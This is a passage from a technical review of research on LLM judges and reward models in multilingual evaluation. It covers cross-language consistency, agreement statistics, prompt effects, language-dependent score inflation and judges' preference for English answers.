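However, the low kappas also reflect real inconsistency, because the judges' rare rejections fall on different answers in different languages. When GPT-3.5 rejected an XQuAD answer in one language, the chance that it also rejected the answer in another language was only about 16%. For GPT-4o on WikiLingua, the chance was 70%. GPT-4o seems to have rejected particular summaries, some of which may have been poor, while GPT-3.5's few rejections look more like scattered mistakes.

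Statisticians disagree about how to treat such cases. According to Moons and Vandervieren, Kilem Gwet considers it unacceptable to estimate chance agreement as if every rating were random. Helena Kraemer and colleagues reply that it is hard for any measure to be reliable when the things being rated are very similar, as a set of correct answers is. Gwet's own measure, AC1, gives GPT-3.5 about 0.96 on XQuAD and GPT-4o about 0.62 on WikiLingua, which reverses their order. But *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) notes that AC1 uses a different model of chance from kappa, so it is not simply a repaired kappa.

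Raw agreement can mislead in the opposite direction. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that it greatly overstates consistency when one label dominates. In a study of values, if a value appears in 2% of conversations, chance alone would produce 96% agreement, so high agreement between the English and Hindi versions would be weak evidence that the judge recognizes that value in both languages. It makes sense to publish raw agreement, kappa and the share of each label together.

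Across all 25 pairings in Fu and Liu's yes-or-no test, the implied raw agreement averages 78%. This means the judges gave different verdicts on the same correct answer in two languages about 22% of the time, which is still a lot. Even GPT-4o did so about 20% of the time on mathematics, where correctness isn't a matter of taste. The finding about multilingual training is less secure. Aya was the most consistent judge by raw agreement, averaging 84% against GPT-4o's 82%, but that may be partly because it accepted more answers, so neither measure settles the question.

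Some of the inconsistency may also be unrelated to language, because a judge can give different verdicts on the same text. Fu and Liu do not report how often that happened. Mistakes lower kappa even when they favour no language, so the share of correct answers that each judge accepted in each language would be a more useful measure of language bias. The main results combine all languages and therefore do not show which ones a judge treated more harshly.

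### Adding wrong answers

A test with only correct answers cannot show whether a judge accepts wrong answers too. It measures sensitivity but not specificity. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026) also included wrong answers. Each judge assessed one right and one wrong answer to each of 311 multiple-choice questions in 23 languages. The wrong answer to a given question was the same in every language.

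Half of the verdicts should now be "no", so chance agreement is about 50% and high raw agreement gives a high kappa. Raw agreement of 96% gave GPT-3.5 a kappa of 0.14 on XQuAD, but would give about 0.92 here. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 reached a kappa of 0.95. Jev, a cheap model that outputs probabilities for the possible verdicts instead of text, reached 0.81, and Qwen3.8-27B reached 0.63. No judge took both tests, so it is unclear how much of the improvement over the 2025 results comes from better models and how much from the better test design.

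Averages hide large differences between languages. Jev's verdicts matched its English ones 93.4% of the time overall, but the rate was 77.5% in Yoruba and 96.8% in Albanian, though both are in the low-resource group. GPT-6.1's accuracy varied far less by language than Qwen's. It was 97.3% in English, 96.1% in Hindi and 93.1% in Yoruba, while Qwen's was 89.9%, 77.8% and 68.8%.

The direction of the errors matters more for comparing languages. In the low-resource group, Jev accepted about one in six of the wrong answers after rejecting them in English. Qwen's new errors mostly came from rejecting right answers. If a chatbot performed equally well in English and Yoruba, Jev's errors would tend to make its Yoruba answers look better than they are, and Qwen's would tend to make them look worse.

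### Voting and reconsidering

Fu and Liu's own remedy was an ensemble in which Llama, Qwen and Aya decide by majority vote. It was more consistent than the least consistent of the three in eight of ten comparisons (verdicts and grades on each of five datasets). This is a weak test, which they justify by saying that a developer may unknowingly pick the worst judge. The ensemble beat its most consistent member in only two of the ten. A developer who can find out which judge is best is generally better off using that one alone.

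Voting works best when the judges make unrelated mistakes. If all three are too generous in Hindi, the majority will be too. The choice of question also matters. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree* found that judges agreed fairly well on whether a reply was a refusal but poorly on its cultural sensitivity, which they also interpreted differently in different languages. Warmth is probably more like cultural sensitivity in this respect.

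In *When Languages Disagree*, Fu and Lu (2026) propose using disagreements between languages to make the judge reconsider, instead of settling them by vote. Their method, SEMJ, has the judge translate an item into several languages and give a verdict and a reason for each version. It calculates the share of language pairs with matching verdicts. If the share is below 0.8, the judge sees all its earlier verdicts and reasons and tries again, for up to three rounds. With so few languages, one dissenting verdict is enough to trigger another round.

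Each test item was equally likely to be right or wrong. With the small model Qwen 2.5 7B as judge, SEMJ raised accuracy from 67% to 73% on Wino-X, a test of what pronouns refer to, and from 74% to 79% on a test of story endings. The stronger models gained too. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 85% to 89% on questions about cause and effect. A simple vote across languages cut Qwen's accuracy on Wino-X from 67% to 50%, the same as guessing.

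Fu and Lu argue that different languages bring out different correct judgments, because at least one verdict is more often right when the judge works in several languages than when it answers repeatedly in one. This suggests that changing the language does more than add ordinary randomness, but it doesn't show that the judge knows more in some languages. Even verdicts chosen by five coin tosses would include at least one right answer 97% of the time. The accuracy gains are better evidence that the disagreements between languages contain useful information.

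The kappas in that study should be treated with caution. GPT-4.1 judged 94.6% of the story endings correctly before SEMJ, but the reported kappa was only 0.29. If every language had the same balanced items, the verdicts on an item in two languages could differ only when one was wrong. That could happen at most 10.8% of the time (twice the 5.4% error rate), so kappa would be at least 0.78. Perhaps the languages did not always get the same version of an item, or kappa was calculated in some other way.

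Another option is to use a stronger judge only when a weaker one's confidence is low. Liu and colleagues sent roughly the least confident tenth of Jev's verdicts to GPT-6.1, which raised accuracy on the multiple-choice questions from 89.6% to 92.7%. They also found that keeping only verdicts with at least 95% confidence raised Jev's accuracy to 99.2% but left only 28% of the items. Such a filter could cause a new problem when comparing languages, by discarding more items, or different kinds of items, in some languages than in others.

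### The same prompt can have opposite effects

Changing the instructions takes less computation than adding judges. Fu and Liu found that GPT-4o became more consistent when it had to explain its grades, with the largest gain on XQuAD, from 0.25 to 0.32. Detailed grading rules did not reliably help. But they tested only one judge, which is risky because the effect of a prompt depends on the judge, as Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) show in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*. They compared nine ways of prompting four judges in 27 languages, most of them African, and collected about 1.07 million scores from 1 to 5.

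Translating the instructions into the language of the text raised the average score given by Google's Gemma 3 by 0.83 points and lowered the average given by Aya to the same texts by 0.32. In Yoruba, Gemma's scores rose by 0.76 and Aya's fell by 2.16. Aya's scores in Spanish rose by 0.22, so the language of the instructions alone could shift its gap between Spanish and Yoruba by more than two points on a five-point scale.

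The exact numbers are uncertain. Gemma's scores with the basic English prompt were unusually low, and other changes to the prompt raised them too. Native speakers checked the translated instructions in only some of the languages, so bad translations may have affected Aya's results. For Jev, translating the instructions made almost no difference to accuracy. Still, a prompt that works well with one judge needs to be tested again with another.

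Mehrabi and colleagues also report that asking the judge to reason step by step gave the smallest differences between languages. Most of that advantage comes from an uneven comparison, because they did not use step-by-step reasoning for translation, the task where scores varied most across languages. On summaries alone, the variation was 2.1% of the average score with step-by-step reasoning and 2.5% when the prompt included a few graded examples.

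### Damaging good answers on purpose

*BabelJudge* tests whether a judge is right by taking a good answer and making it worse, for instance by cutting off the end, changing the numbers, shuffling the sentences or repeating some of them. The judge then compares the original with the damaged copy in both orders. The original should win, so no human needs to label the pair.

Its first test used a compressed version of Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge picked the original in 81.5% of decided comparisons in English, 83.5% in Hindi, 77% in Arabic and 66% in Swahili. In Swahili, it gave the same verdict in both answer orders only 48% of the time. It preferred answers padded with repetition more often in Hindi (25%) than in English (7.5%). If other judges share that weakness, a chatbot that is wordier in Hindi could gain an unearned advantage in that language.

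The test used only ten original answers per language. The padding result, for example, compares 10 out of 40 verdicts in Hindi with 3 out of 40 in English. On the paper's combined reliability score, Hindi scored 0.714 and Swahili 0.550. This is a drop of 16 points, or 23% in relative terms, but the paper describes it as a 23-point gap.

Deliberately damaging a copy of an answer makes the right verdict known, but the damage may also be more severe in some languages than in others. One method deletes names by removing words with capital letters, which the Hindi and Arabic scripts don't have. If the method leaves more of an answer intact in those languages, the original and the copy are harder to tell apart, and the judge scores lower even if it judges those languages as well as any other.

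### Consistent but wrong

A judge that called every answer correct would be fully consistent across languages and get a perfect score in Fu and Liu's test. It would be just as consistent in Liu and colleagues' test, but wrong half the time. Making a judge more consistent can also make it less accurate. When Fu and Lu ran SEMJ for more than three rounds, consistency kept rising while accuracy fell. They suggest that the extra rounds suppressed useful disagreement between languages.

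Qualities like warmth have no answer key that could expose such errors. A judge might treat every exclamation mark as a sign of warmth in every language and score well on consistency. But if people use more exclamation marks in one language than in another, the judge's scores would show a false difference in warmth between the two languages.

These tests also don't measure family preference. Fu and Liu's judges assessed reference answers from existing datasets, not answers by their own and rival model families. Liu and colleagues used the options of multiple-choice questions. In BabelJudge, both answers come from the same original, so a preference for its author would largely cancel out. A judge could do well on all of these tests and still favour text from its own family, more in some languages than in others.

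## Identical answers scored higher in lower-resource languages

A judge's inconsistencies distort a comparison of languages most when they consistently favor the same languages. In *Language-Dependent Miscalibration in Multilingual LLM Evaluators*, a 2026 workshop paper that they later expanded, Zhou, Resck and colleagues had eight models score the same answers in 23 languages. Average scores were higher in languages such as Hindi and Greek than in English and most other Western European languages. The averages differed among the judges by about half a point on a five-point scale.

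### Eight evaluators and 400 weak answers

Four of the eight were judges of the kind already described: Aya Expanse 32B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B and M-Prometheus 14B, which its developers built to judge in many languages. Each read a request and an answer and gave the answer a whole-number score from 1 to 5, without explaining it.

The other four were reward models. A reward model takes a request and an answer and outputs a single score for the answer's quality, on its own scale. It receives no instructions or grading criteria. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, and use its scores to train chatbots. Two of the four were built on Llama 3.1 8B, one on Qwen 2 7B and one on Gemma 2 27B.

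The answers came from *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), a dataset for testing reward models. Each item has a request, a better answer and a worse one. Zhou and colleagues scored only the worse answers because scores for the better ones bunch together, which would hide differences between languages. For every language, they scored 100 answers in each of four categories (chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning).

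Zhou and colleagues describe the text as professionally translated, but Gureja and colleagues report using Google Translate. People then evaluated the translations, and the researchers removed items whose requests had several errors or depended on ideas specific to English. The content is therefore roughly the same in every language, but the English text is original and the rest is mostly machine translation.

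### Which languages score highest

The table shows the average scores for ten of the 23 languages. The reward models' scores are in standard deviations from each model's own average.

| Language | Four judges (1–5) | Four reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | +0.22 |
| Greek | 3.51 | +0.54 |
| Persian | 3.50 | +0.17 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | +0.29 |
| Arabic | 3.39 | +0.22 |
| Russian | 3.35 | +0.07 |
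| Indonesian | 3.30 | −0.38 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |
| French | 3.23 | −0.30 |
| Italian | 3.20 | −0.07 |

Hindi is an outlier in the judges' scores, and without it the range across languages shrinks from 0.51 points to 0.31. The gap between Hindi and English is 0.75 points for the harder chat questions and about 0.3 for safety and reasoning. Hebrew scores well overall but ties with Polish for the lowest average on reasoning.

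Some of the judges' bias may come from their instructions, which were in the same language as the answer. Translating the instructions strongly affected scores in Mehrabi and colleagues' tests. But reward models, which get no instructions, also scored English lowest, so the instructions can't explain all of the bias.

The differences between languages are too large to be chance, but they are small next to the differences between answers. Based on the published test statistics, language accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in the judges' scores and 6.5% of the variation in the most affected reward model's scores. At 1%, a language's average score typically differs from the overall average by a tenth of a standard deviation. That is enough to matter for a study like Anthropic's, where Sonnet 4.6's lean towards warmth is only 0.17 standard deviations.

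Two newer judges, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, also scored identical answers higher in lower-resource languages. Both are well behind the best models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether stronger judges do the same.

### Is scarce data the reason?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that evaluators score more generously in lower-resource languages. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's resources and its average score is −0.81, where −1 would mean that the score fell with every step up in resources.

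"Lower-resource" is a loose description of the languages that benefit, since none of the 23 languages is truly low-resource. The paper classes 17 of them, including Hindi, Arabic and Persian, as high-resource and the other six as mid-resource. The judges' averages are close, at 3.34 for the high-resource languages and 3.40 for the mid-resource ones. A split of 17 and 6 languages can't produce a rank correlation stronger than 0.76 in either direction, so the correlation of −0.81 must come from a finer measure of resources.

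Script fits the results about as well as resource level does. The five languages that the reward models score highest (Greek, Hebrew, Arabic, Hindi and Ukrainian) all use non-Latin scripts, and so do six of the judges' top seven. The reward models score Indonesian, a mid-resource language in Latin script, second from the bottom. Chinese is an exception, since it uses a non-Latin script but the reward models score it third from the bottom.

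### Generous to everything, or only to bad answers?

Because the test used only the worse answers, its result has two possible explanations. The evaluators may score all answers higher in Hindi, or they may have more trouble telling good answers from bad ones in Hindi, and so score bad answers too high and good answers too low.

Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *MM-Eval*, found evidence for the second. They used reading-comprehension exercises that people had translated into 122 languages. They made incoherent bad versions by combining passages, questions and answer choices from different exercises. In lower-resource languages, evaluators tended to score the good versions lower and the bad versions higher than in other languages. A judge that is weak in a language may fail to detect that a question is unrelated to its passage.

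This would also explain why earlier studies found the opposite. *Fairness or Fluency?* cites several in which judges gave higher scores in higher-resource languages. In one of them, by Fu and Liu, the judges were given only correct answers. If scores move towards the middle in languages that a judge handles less well, correct answers will score lower in those languages and weak answers will score higher.

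A judge can make a weak chatbot look better in Hindi than in English, and a strong one look worse, even when each chatbot is equally good in both languages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge gives good answers 4.5 in English and 4.2 in Hindi, and bad answers 2.5 in English and 3.0 in Hindi. A chatbot whose answers are 20% good in both languages averages 2.9 in English and 3.24 in Hindi. One whose answers are 90% good averages 4.3 in English and 4.08 in Hindi.

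Zhou and colleagues' data contain a hint of this squeeze. After they subtracted each language's average, the reward models' scores varied most in English, with a standard deviation of 5.92, and least in Persian (4.69), Turkish (4.70) and Hindi (4.70). Both effects could be present, and average scores for the better answers in each language would help to separate them.

Son and colleagues' Language Consistency Index takes the gap between the scores of good and bad answers in each language, divides it by the largest gap in any language and averages the results. In the invented example, the gaps are 2.0 and 1.2, so the index is (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.8. A bonus that raised the scores of good and bad Hindi answers equally would leave both gaps unchanged, so the index alone can't detect it.

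### A possible bonus for machine translation

A judge's choice may also depend on whether a text was machine-translated. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*. For 200 items in each of 30 languages, they made a second version of every human-written text by machine-translating it into another language and back. GPT-4o compared the two versions in both orders. Among the pairs where it made the same choice both times, it picked the machine-translated version far more often in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

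A preference like that could raise the scores of every language except English in Gureja and colleagues' dataset, with the largest increases in languages with little data. But Zhang and colleagues compared texts within one language, so they did not measure whether translated Hindi gains an advantage over original English. Son and colleagues found that bad answers received inflated scores even when people had translated the text, so machine translation is probably not the whole explanation.

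If a judge gives machine-translated text higher scores, it might not do the same for replies that Claude writes directly in Hindi. A check that uses translated conversations, such as Anthropic's, could then make the judge look more biased than it is on ordinary replies.

### Why ranking accuracy misses the problem

Researchers usually validate reward models and judges by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. Both answers in a pair are in the same language, so a bonus for that language drops out:

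(quality of A + bonus) − (quality of B + bonus) = quality of A − quality of B

Gureja and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy at ranking pairs of answers was similar across the languages they tested, ranging from 81.9% to 85.2%, with 83.2% in Hindi and 83.7% in Arabic. These figures don't measure whether its scores are higher in some languages than in others, because a judge could add two points to every Hindi answer and still rank every Hindi pair correctly.

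The bonus matters as soon as someone applies one threshold to every language. A developer might, for example, accept any answer above a fixed score and block the rest. Zhou and colleagues calculated the acceptance rate, the share of answers that would pass. For the Llama-based reward model from the developer Skywork, on safety questions, the results were:

| Language | Pairwise accuracy | Acceptance rate |
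|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 23% |
| Ukrainian | 87% | 67% |

The acceptance rates differ by 44 points, although the accuracies are only six points apart. The answers being scored are the worse ones in their pairs, so a safety filter built this way would let many more bad answers through in Ukrainian. Across the reward models, acceptance rates varied by up to 34 points even where pairwise accuracy was about 95%.

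Pairwise accuracy does show some differences between languages. The other Llama-based reward model ranked 97% of English chat pairs correctly but only 56% of Hebrew ones, barely better than guessing. The published accuracies also count ties as correct, which inflates the four judges' results because their whole-number scores from 1 to 5 often tie.

Yes-or-no labels are more like applying a threshold than ranking, because they depend on how much warmth counts as enough. A judge could accurately pick the warmer of two Hindi replies and still apply a different standard for "warm" in Hindi than in Russian.

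### Uncertainty explains only part of the lean

Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model with a vague idea of good writing in a language has no strict standard to hold an answer to, and so scores it generously. To test this, they split each score into four parts:

score = content + β × surprise + language offset + noise

Content is the score the answer would get if language played no role. Surprise measures how improbable the text is under the model, and β is how much the score rises per unit of surprise. The language offset is a fixed bonus or penalty for every answer in a given language.

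The main measure of surprise is the negative log-likelihood. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer, and the measure is the sum of −log(probability) over all the tokens. Across the 23 languages, average surprise and average score have a correlation of 0.81 when the four reward models are combined. For individual models, the correlation is between 0.35 and 0.67, and the lowest figure could be due to chance.

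Perplexity is based on the average surprise per token, but Zhou and colleagues use the total. They argue that tokenizers split text in unfamiliar languages into more tokens, so averaging hides the difficulty. For one of the Llama-based models, the total is 9,441 in Hebrew and 3,603 in English, while the average per token is almost the same (33.97 and 33.52).

The correlation may simply reflect how finely the model splits a language into tokens, rather than how unsure it is. Dividing those totals by the averages gives about 278 tokens for a Hebrew answer and 107 for its English equivalent, so nearly all of the difference in total surprise comes from the number of tokens. The averages are also suspiciously high. A model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary would have an average surprise of only about 11.8, in natural logarithms.

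Other measures of uncertainty don't use token probabilities and are more convincing. One reward model rates five attributes of an answer separately, and the disagreement among those ratings correlates with the score across languages at 0.73. For the Qwen and Llama judges, the researchers sampled five judgments with written reasoning for each answer and measured how much the judgments differed in meaning. This correlated with the score at 0.68 and 0.65 respectively. Judges do seem to give higher scores in languages where their verdicts are less certain.

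Uncertainty explains only part of the difference. Zhou and colleagues predicted the reward models' scores from surprise alone, from language alone and from both. Adding language to surprise improved the prediction in 15 of the 16 combinations of reward model and category. How much each factor explained varied greatly. For Skywork's Llama-based model on harder chat questions, surprise alone explained 1.4% of the variation in scores and language alone 16.5%. For the Qwen-based model on reasoning, surprise alone explained 21.9% and language alone 0.7%.

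A simple effect of uncertainty also does not easily explain the pattern within single languages. If surprise raised scores, more surprising Hindi answers, for example, should score higher than less surprising ones. On harder chat questions, the Qwen-based reward model did give more surprising answers higher scores in all 23 languages, but one of the Llama-based models gave them lower scores in all 23, on the same answers. For ordinary chat, where surprise had a clear effect, it lowered scores more often than it raised them, which fits the preference for predictable text that Zhang and colleagues describe.

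Uncertainty therefore plausibly contributes to the higher scores, but this has not been established. Other differences between English and Hindi, Greek and Hebrew, such as script or translation quality, could produce a similar correlation across 23 languages.

### Subtracting an offset for each language

A simple correction removes much of the effect, whatever its cause. Zhou and colleagues subtracted the average score over all languages from each language's average, then subtracted this offset from every score in that language. This is equivalent to setting a separate threshold for each language.

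After the correction, the average gap between the highest and lowest acceptance rates across the 16 combinations fell from 33.4 percentage points to 11.6. The gap in each combination shrank by 60.9% on average. It narrowed most for harder chat questions, from 43.0 points to 13.0.

Subtracting each language's average makes the averages equal by definition, so the correction was bound to remove 100% of the variation between them. The paper also reports this figure as confirmation that a single offset captures the variation, but that claim has to be tested with the acceptance rates instead.

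After the correction, the shares of answers scoring above a threshold still differ between languages for two reasons. First, scores spread more widely in some languages than in others, so two languages with the same average can have different shares above the threshold. Second, some answers gain or lose more in a particular language than its offset predicts. These answer-specific differences account for 18.8% of the variation that remains after the correction, ranging from 10.8% for the Qwen-based model to 25.3% for the Gemma-based one. Some of them may come from individual bad translations.

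Separate thresholds also require software to identify the language correctly. For Skywork's Llama-based model on safety questions, the median score is −22.06 in English and −13.45 in Hindi, so thresholds set at these scores accept half of the answers in each language. When the researchers wrapped Hindi content in English text and applied the English threshold, 75% passed.

To use this method on real conversations, researchers would have to estimate the offsets from parallel text. Subtracting Hindi's average warmth from every Hindi conversation would erase any real difference between languages along with the bias. The offset would also have to suit the kind of answers being studied. If judges do squeeze scores towards the middle, an offset estimated from weak answers could make the scores of good ones less accurate.

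### What a judge from another family would change

Replacing a suspect same-family judge with one from another company helps only with errors that the new judge doesn't share. Zhou and colleagues compared the eight evaluators by correlating their average scores across languages. A correlation of 1 would mean that two evaluators favour the same languages in the same proportions.

An evaluator's model family is a poor guide to which languages it will favour. The two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B have a correlation of 0.59. Correlations between families are often weaker, but Skywork's Llama-based model correlates more strongly with the Qwen-based reward model (0.77) than with the other Llama-based one. Its correlation with the Llama 3.1 70B judge is 0.21. Skywork's two reward models, which were built on different base models, have a correlation of 0.25.

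Over all four categories, the 28 correlations average 0.31, and with 23 languages only eight are large enough to rule out chance comfortably. Zhou and colleagues call the overall agreement remarkably high, but the average correlation they cite, 0.53, is only for harder chat questions.

The evaluators agree more about the extremes. All eight gave Hindi a higher average than English. If a study found more of some quality in Hindi than in English, the same result from a second judge would therefore be weak confirmation, since both judges may share the same error. Using the second judge would remove any preference the first had for its own family, including one that varied by language, but it would not remove a language bias that both judges share.

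For other languages, changing the judge can reverse which language scores higher. Averaged over the four categories, Qwen scored Arabic 0.36 points above English, while M-Prometheus scored it 0.35 points below. Swapping one judge for the other would move the gap between the two languages by 0.71 points on identical content. A researcher could easily mistake that shift for the removal of family preference, although the study did not compare text by models from the judges' own families with text by other models. Before interpreting the effect of a change of judge, researchers need to know how each judge scores the same text in each language.

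### The overlap with Claude's warmth

The table shows these rankings for the languages at the ends of Anthropic's axis from warmth to rigor. In the last two columns, 1 is the highest average score among the 23 languages and 23 is the lowest.

| Language | Anthropic's result | Rank with judges | Rank with reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Most warmth | 1 | 4 |
| Arabic | Second most warmth | 9 | 3 |
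| Russian | Among the most rigor | 11 | 13 |
| English | Among the most rigor | 18 | 23 |

The two languages in which Claude seemed warmest both score higher than the two in which it seemed most rigorous, so biased labels could explain at least part of Anthropic's result. But with only four languages, a random order would put the same two on top one time in six. Russian is also in the middle of both rankings, so a general bias of this kind would not explain why Claude seemed especially rigorous in Russian.

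A quality score is also different from a warmth label. If Claude were more willing to mark any value as present in Hindi, it would mark more rigor as well as more warmth, and the two would at least partly cancel on an axis with warmth at one end and rigor at the other. Hindi would shift towards warmth only if Claude were more generous with labels such as "encouragement" than with labels such as "accuracy". That could happen if a judge reads tone more easily than it checks facts in Hindi, but Zhou and colleagues asked only for overall quality, so their results can't show whether it does.

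They also did not test Sonnet 4.6, and the disagreement over Arabic shows that it is risky to assume one judge favors the same languages as another. The translation test that The Decoder describes is more relevant to the question because it covers the value labels themselves.

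## English answers against answers in other languages

Judges that score one answer at a time tend to give English answers low scores. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) report in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* that two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, placed English among their three lowest-scoring languages in every test. But when a judge chooses between an English answer and one in another language, it often picks the English one.

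### Choosing between a right and a wrong answer

*Fairness or Fluency?* tests judges on 11,478 multiple-choice exam questions, which professionals translated from English into 14 languages. For each question, the judge must pick the better of two answers, one correct and one wrong. It can't declare a tie or explain its choice. The seven judges include GPT-5.1, Llama 3.3 70B, two Qwen3 models, Aya Expanse and M-Prometheus. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore the language of the answers.

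When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. In those last two, Llama and the smaller Qwen3 model did little better than guessing. The amount of training text can't fully explain this, because the judges did better in Italian than in Japanese or Chinese, which have more text online. Similarity to English may also help.

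The gap between English and other languages was smallest in mathematics and engineering and largest in subjects such as psychology, business and economics. The paper attributes this pattern to cultural content. But the judges had no reference answer, so their judgments also depended on their subject knowledge, and the gap may partly reflect differences in that knowledge between languages.

An answer key has one advantage over human preferences, which is that it doesn't depend on how readily annotators call a tie. Mikhailov and colleagues found that their annotators rated two answers equally natural in 2.5% of Hindi comparisons and 95.1% of French ones. This difference makes it hard to compare a judge's agreement with people in one language to its agreement in another.

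### Measuring a preference for English

For pairs in different languages, the paper defines a judge's preference for English as

English preference = accuracy when the English answer is correct − accuracy when the other answer is correct

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the questions are in English and the judge is right 85% of the time when the English answer is correct and 65% of the time when the Hindi answer is correct. Its English preference is the difference, 20 points. It picks English in 85% of the first group of pairs and, wrongly, in 35% of the second. Because the two groups are the same size, it picks English 60% of the time overall, while a fair judge would pick it 50% of the time.

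Most judges preferred English answers to those in most other languages when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, Aya still preferred the English answer for almost every language, M-Prometheus almost always preferred the non-English answer, and Prometheus 2's preference depended on the language. GPT-5.1 judged the mixed-language pairs in only one order, so its results may also reflect a preference for the first or second position.

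The paper concludes that the answer's language matters more than the question's. For mixed pairs, its "answer effect" is the judge's English preference, averaged across English and translated questions. Its "question effect" is the average accuracy lost when the question is translated. If the judge in the example scores 80% and 72% when the questions are in Hindi, its English preference falls to 8 points. The answer effect is then 14 points and the question effect is −1, so translating the question slightly improved accuracy. In the paper, translating the question helped every judge with some languages, including French and Portuguese.

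The same conclusion is less certain for pairs in one language, because the paper seems to swap the formulas for the two effects. The formula labelled "question effect" subtracts the accuracy with translated answers. If the chart follows the formulas instead of the labels, the question's language mattered more in those pairs.

A judge can also pick English answers too often without having a preference for English itself. If its Yoruba is very poor, it has to decide by checking the English answer alone. Exam writers make wrong answers plausible, so the judge may accept many wrong English answers while rejecting few correct ones.

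### What perplexity leaves unexplained

Judges may choose English answers because English text is more familiar to them, an explanation researchers have also proposed for self-preference. *Fairness or Fluency?* tests this by measuring the perplexity of each answer and using the probabilities of the two possible verdicts to measure the strength of the judge's preference. Before measuring perplexity, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite the answers in the judge's own style so that unfamiliar phrasing would not raise their perplexity.

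When M-Prometheus compared English and Chinese answers, it tended to prefer the one with lower perplexity (the less surprising text), but the correlation was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in its preferences. When the difference in perplexity was the same, M-Prometheus favoured an English answer more strongly over a Chinese answer than over another English one.

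The researchers then predicted the preferences from perplexity alone and from perplexity and language together. Adding language improved the prediction, most for low-resource languages such as Yoruba and much less for Chinese. So perplexity, as they measured it, doesn't fully explain the preference for English.

Unfamiliarity could still explain more than these figures suggest. The paper acknowledges that errors in measuring perplexity would make language look more important than it is. Zhou and colleagues argue that perplexity can also hide how unfamiliar a language is, because it is an average per token. Nobody has repeated the test on mixed pairs using total surprise, the measure they propose instead.

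### The same comparison in English, Chinese and a mixture

*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) introduced Judge-LS, a test of whether a judge makes the same choice after the text is translated. It uses LLMBar, a set of 419 instructions, each with two answers, one of which objectively follows the instruction better. Of these items, 319 are adversarial, meaning they were designed to mislead a judge. GPT-4.1 Mini translated every item into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English, and was prompted to preserve any mistakes. Four commercial models then judged each pair of answers in both orders and could declare a tie.

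| Judge | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Chinese | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 77.9% | 71.7% | 14.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.5% | 74.0% | 14.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.5% | 83.3% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 86.5% | 11.1% |

Mixed text changed 10.7% to 12.9% of the verdicts. Gains and losses in accuracy were unequal. For GPT-4.1 Mini in Chinese, the published figures imply that about 10% of verdicts went from right to wrong and about 4% from wrong to right.

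Language may not be responsible for all of these changes. Swapping the order of the two English answers changed 9.3% to 15.0% of verdicts, about as many as translation did. Yin did not test how many verdicts rewording the items in English would change. No bilingual reader checked the translations, so some may also have altered which answer was better. An automatic check flagged 19 items as risky, but without them 9.1% to 13.8% of verdicts still changed.

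Mixing languages made the judges more sensitive to the order of the answers. On average, swapping the answers changed 12.1% of verdicts in English, 14.9% in Chinese and 18.1% in mixed text. Gemini's rate rose from 10.3% in English to 22.2% in mixed text. If a study shows each pair in only one order, an apparent effect of language could therefore be a preference for the first answer.

### An answer against its own translation

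Yin also had the judges compare the better English answer with its Chinese translation. The right verdict is a tie, and the judges usually gave one. The table shows the verdicts from 838 comparisons per judge.

| Judge | Tie | English preferred | Chinese preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.5% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 95.6% | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.6% | 3.1% | 4.3% |
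| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.3% | 2.6% | 15.0% |

All four judges chose Chinese more often than English, but the evidence is strong only for Claude (126 choices to 22) and GPT-4.1 Mini (31 to 6). The results for Gemini (36 to 26) and DeepSeek (15 to 6) could easily be chance.

Even the clear results might not reflect a preference for Chinese. GPT-4.1 Mini wrote the translations, so as a judge it was comparing its own wording with text it hadn't written. That can't explain Claude's choices, but translation can also tidy up an answer. A general preference for machine-translated text, which Zhang and colleagues designed a test to measure, might also favor the Chinese answers.

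### Hedged answers and a fault in the benchmark

Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, used both formats on the same answers to test whether judges penalize hedged answers, which contain phrases such as "I think" or "probably". Earlier research had found such a penalty in English. Datta and Baitalik extended the question to Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English.

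Their pilot seemed to confirm the penalty. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, assessed each answer alone against a reference and accepted 19 of the 20 correct assertive answers but only 12 of the 20 correct hedged ones. When the researchers read the errors, they found that some of the Hindi sentences were unnatural or ambiguous, so the judge could reasonably have misread them.

The penalty disappeared after the sentence templates were rewritten and the benchmark was expanded from 5 questions to 320. The judge accepted 99.84% of the correct assertive answers and 99.92% of the correct hedged ones, with almost no difference between languages. Seven of the ten remaining errors also came from a flaw in the benchmark, where one question counted "Luna" as a wrong answer for the Moon. Because the number of questions grew at the same time, the study doesn't show exactly how much of the original penalty came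 from bad wording.

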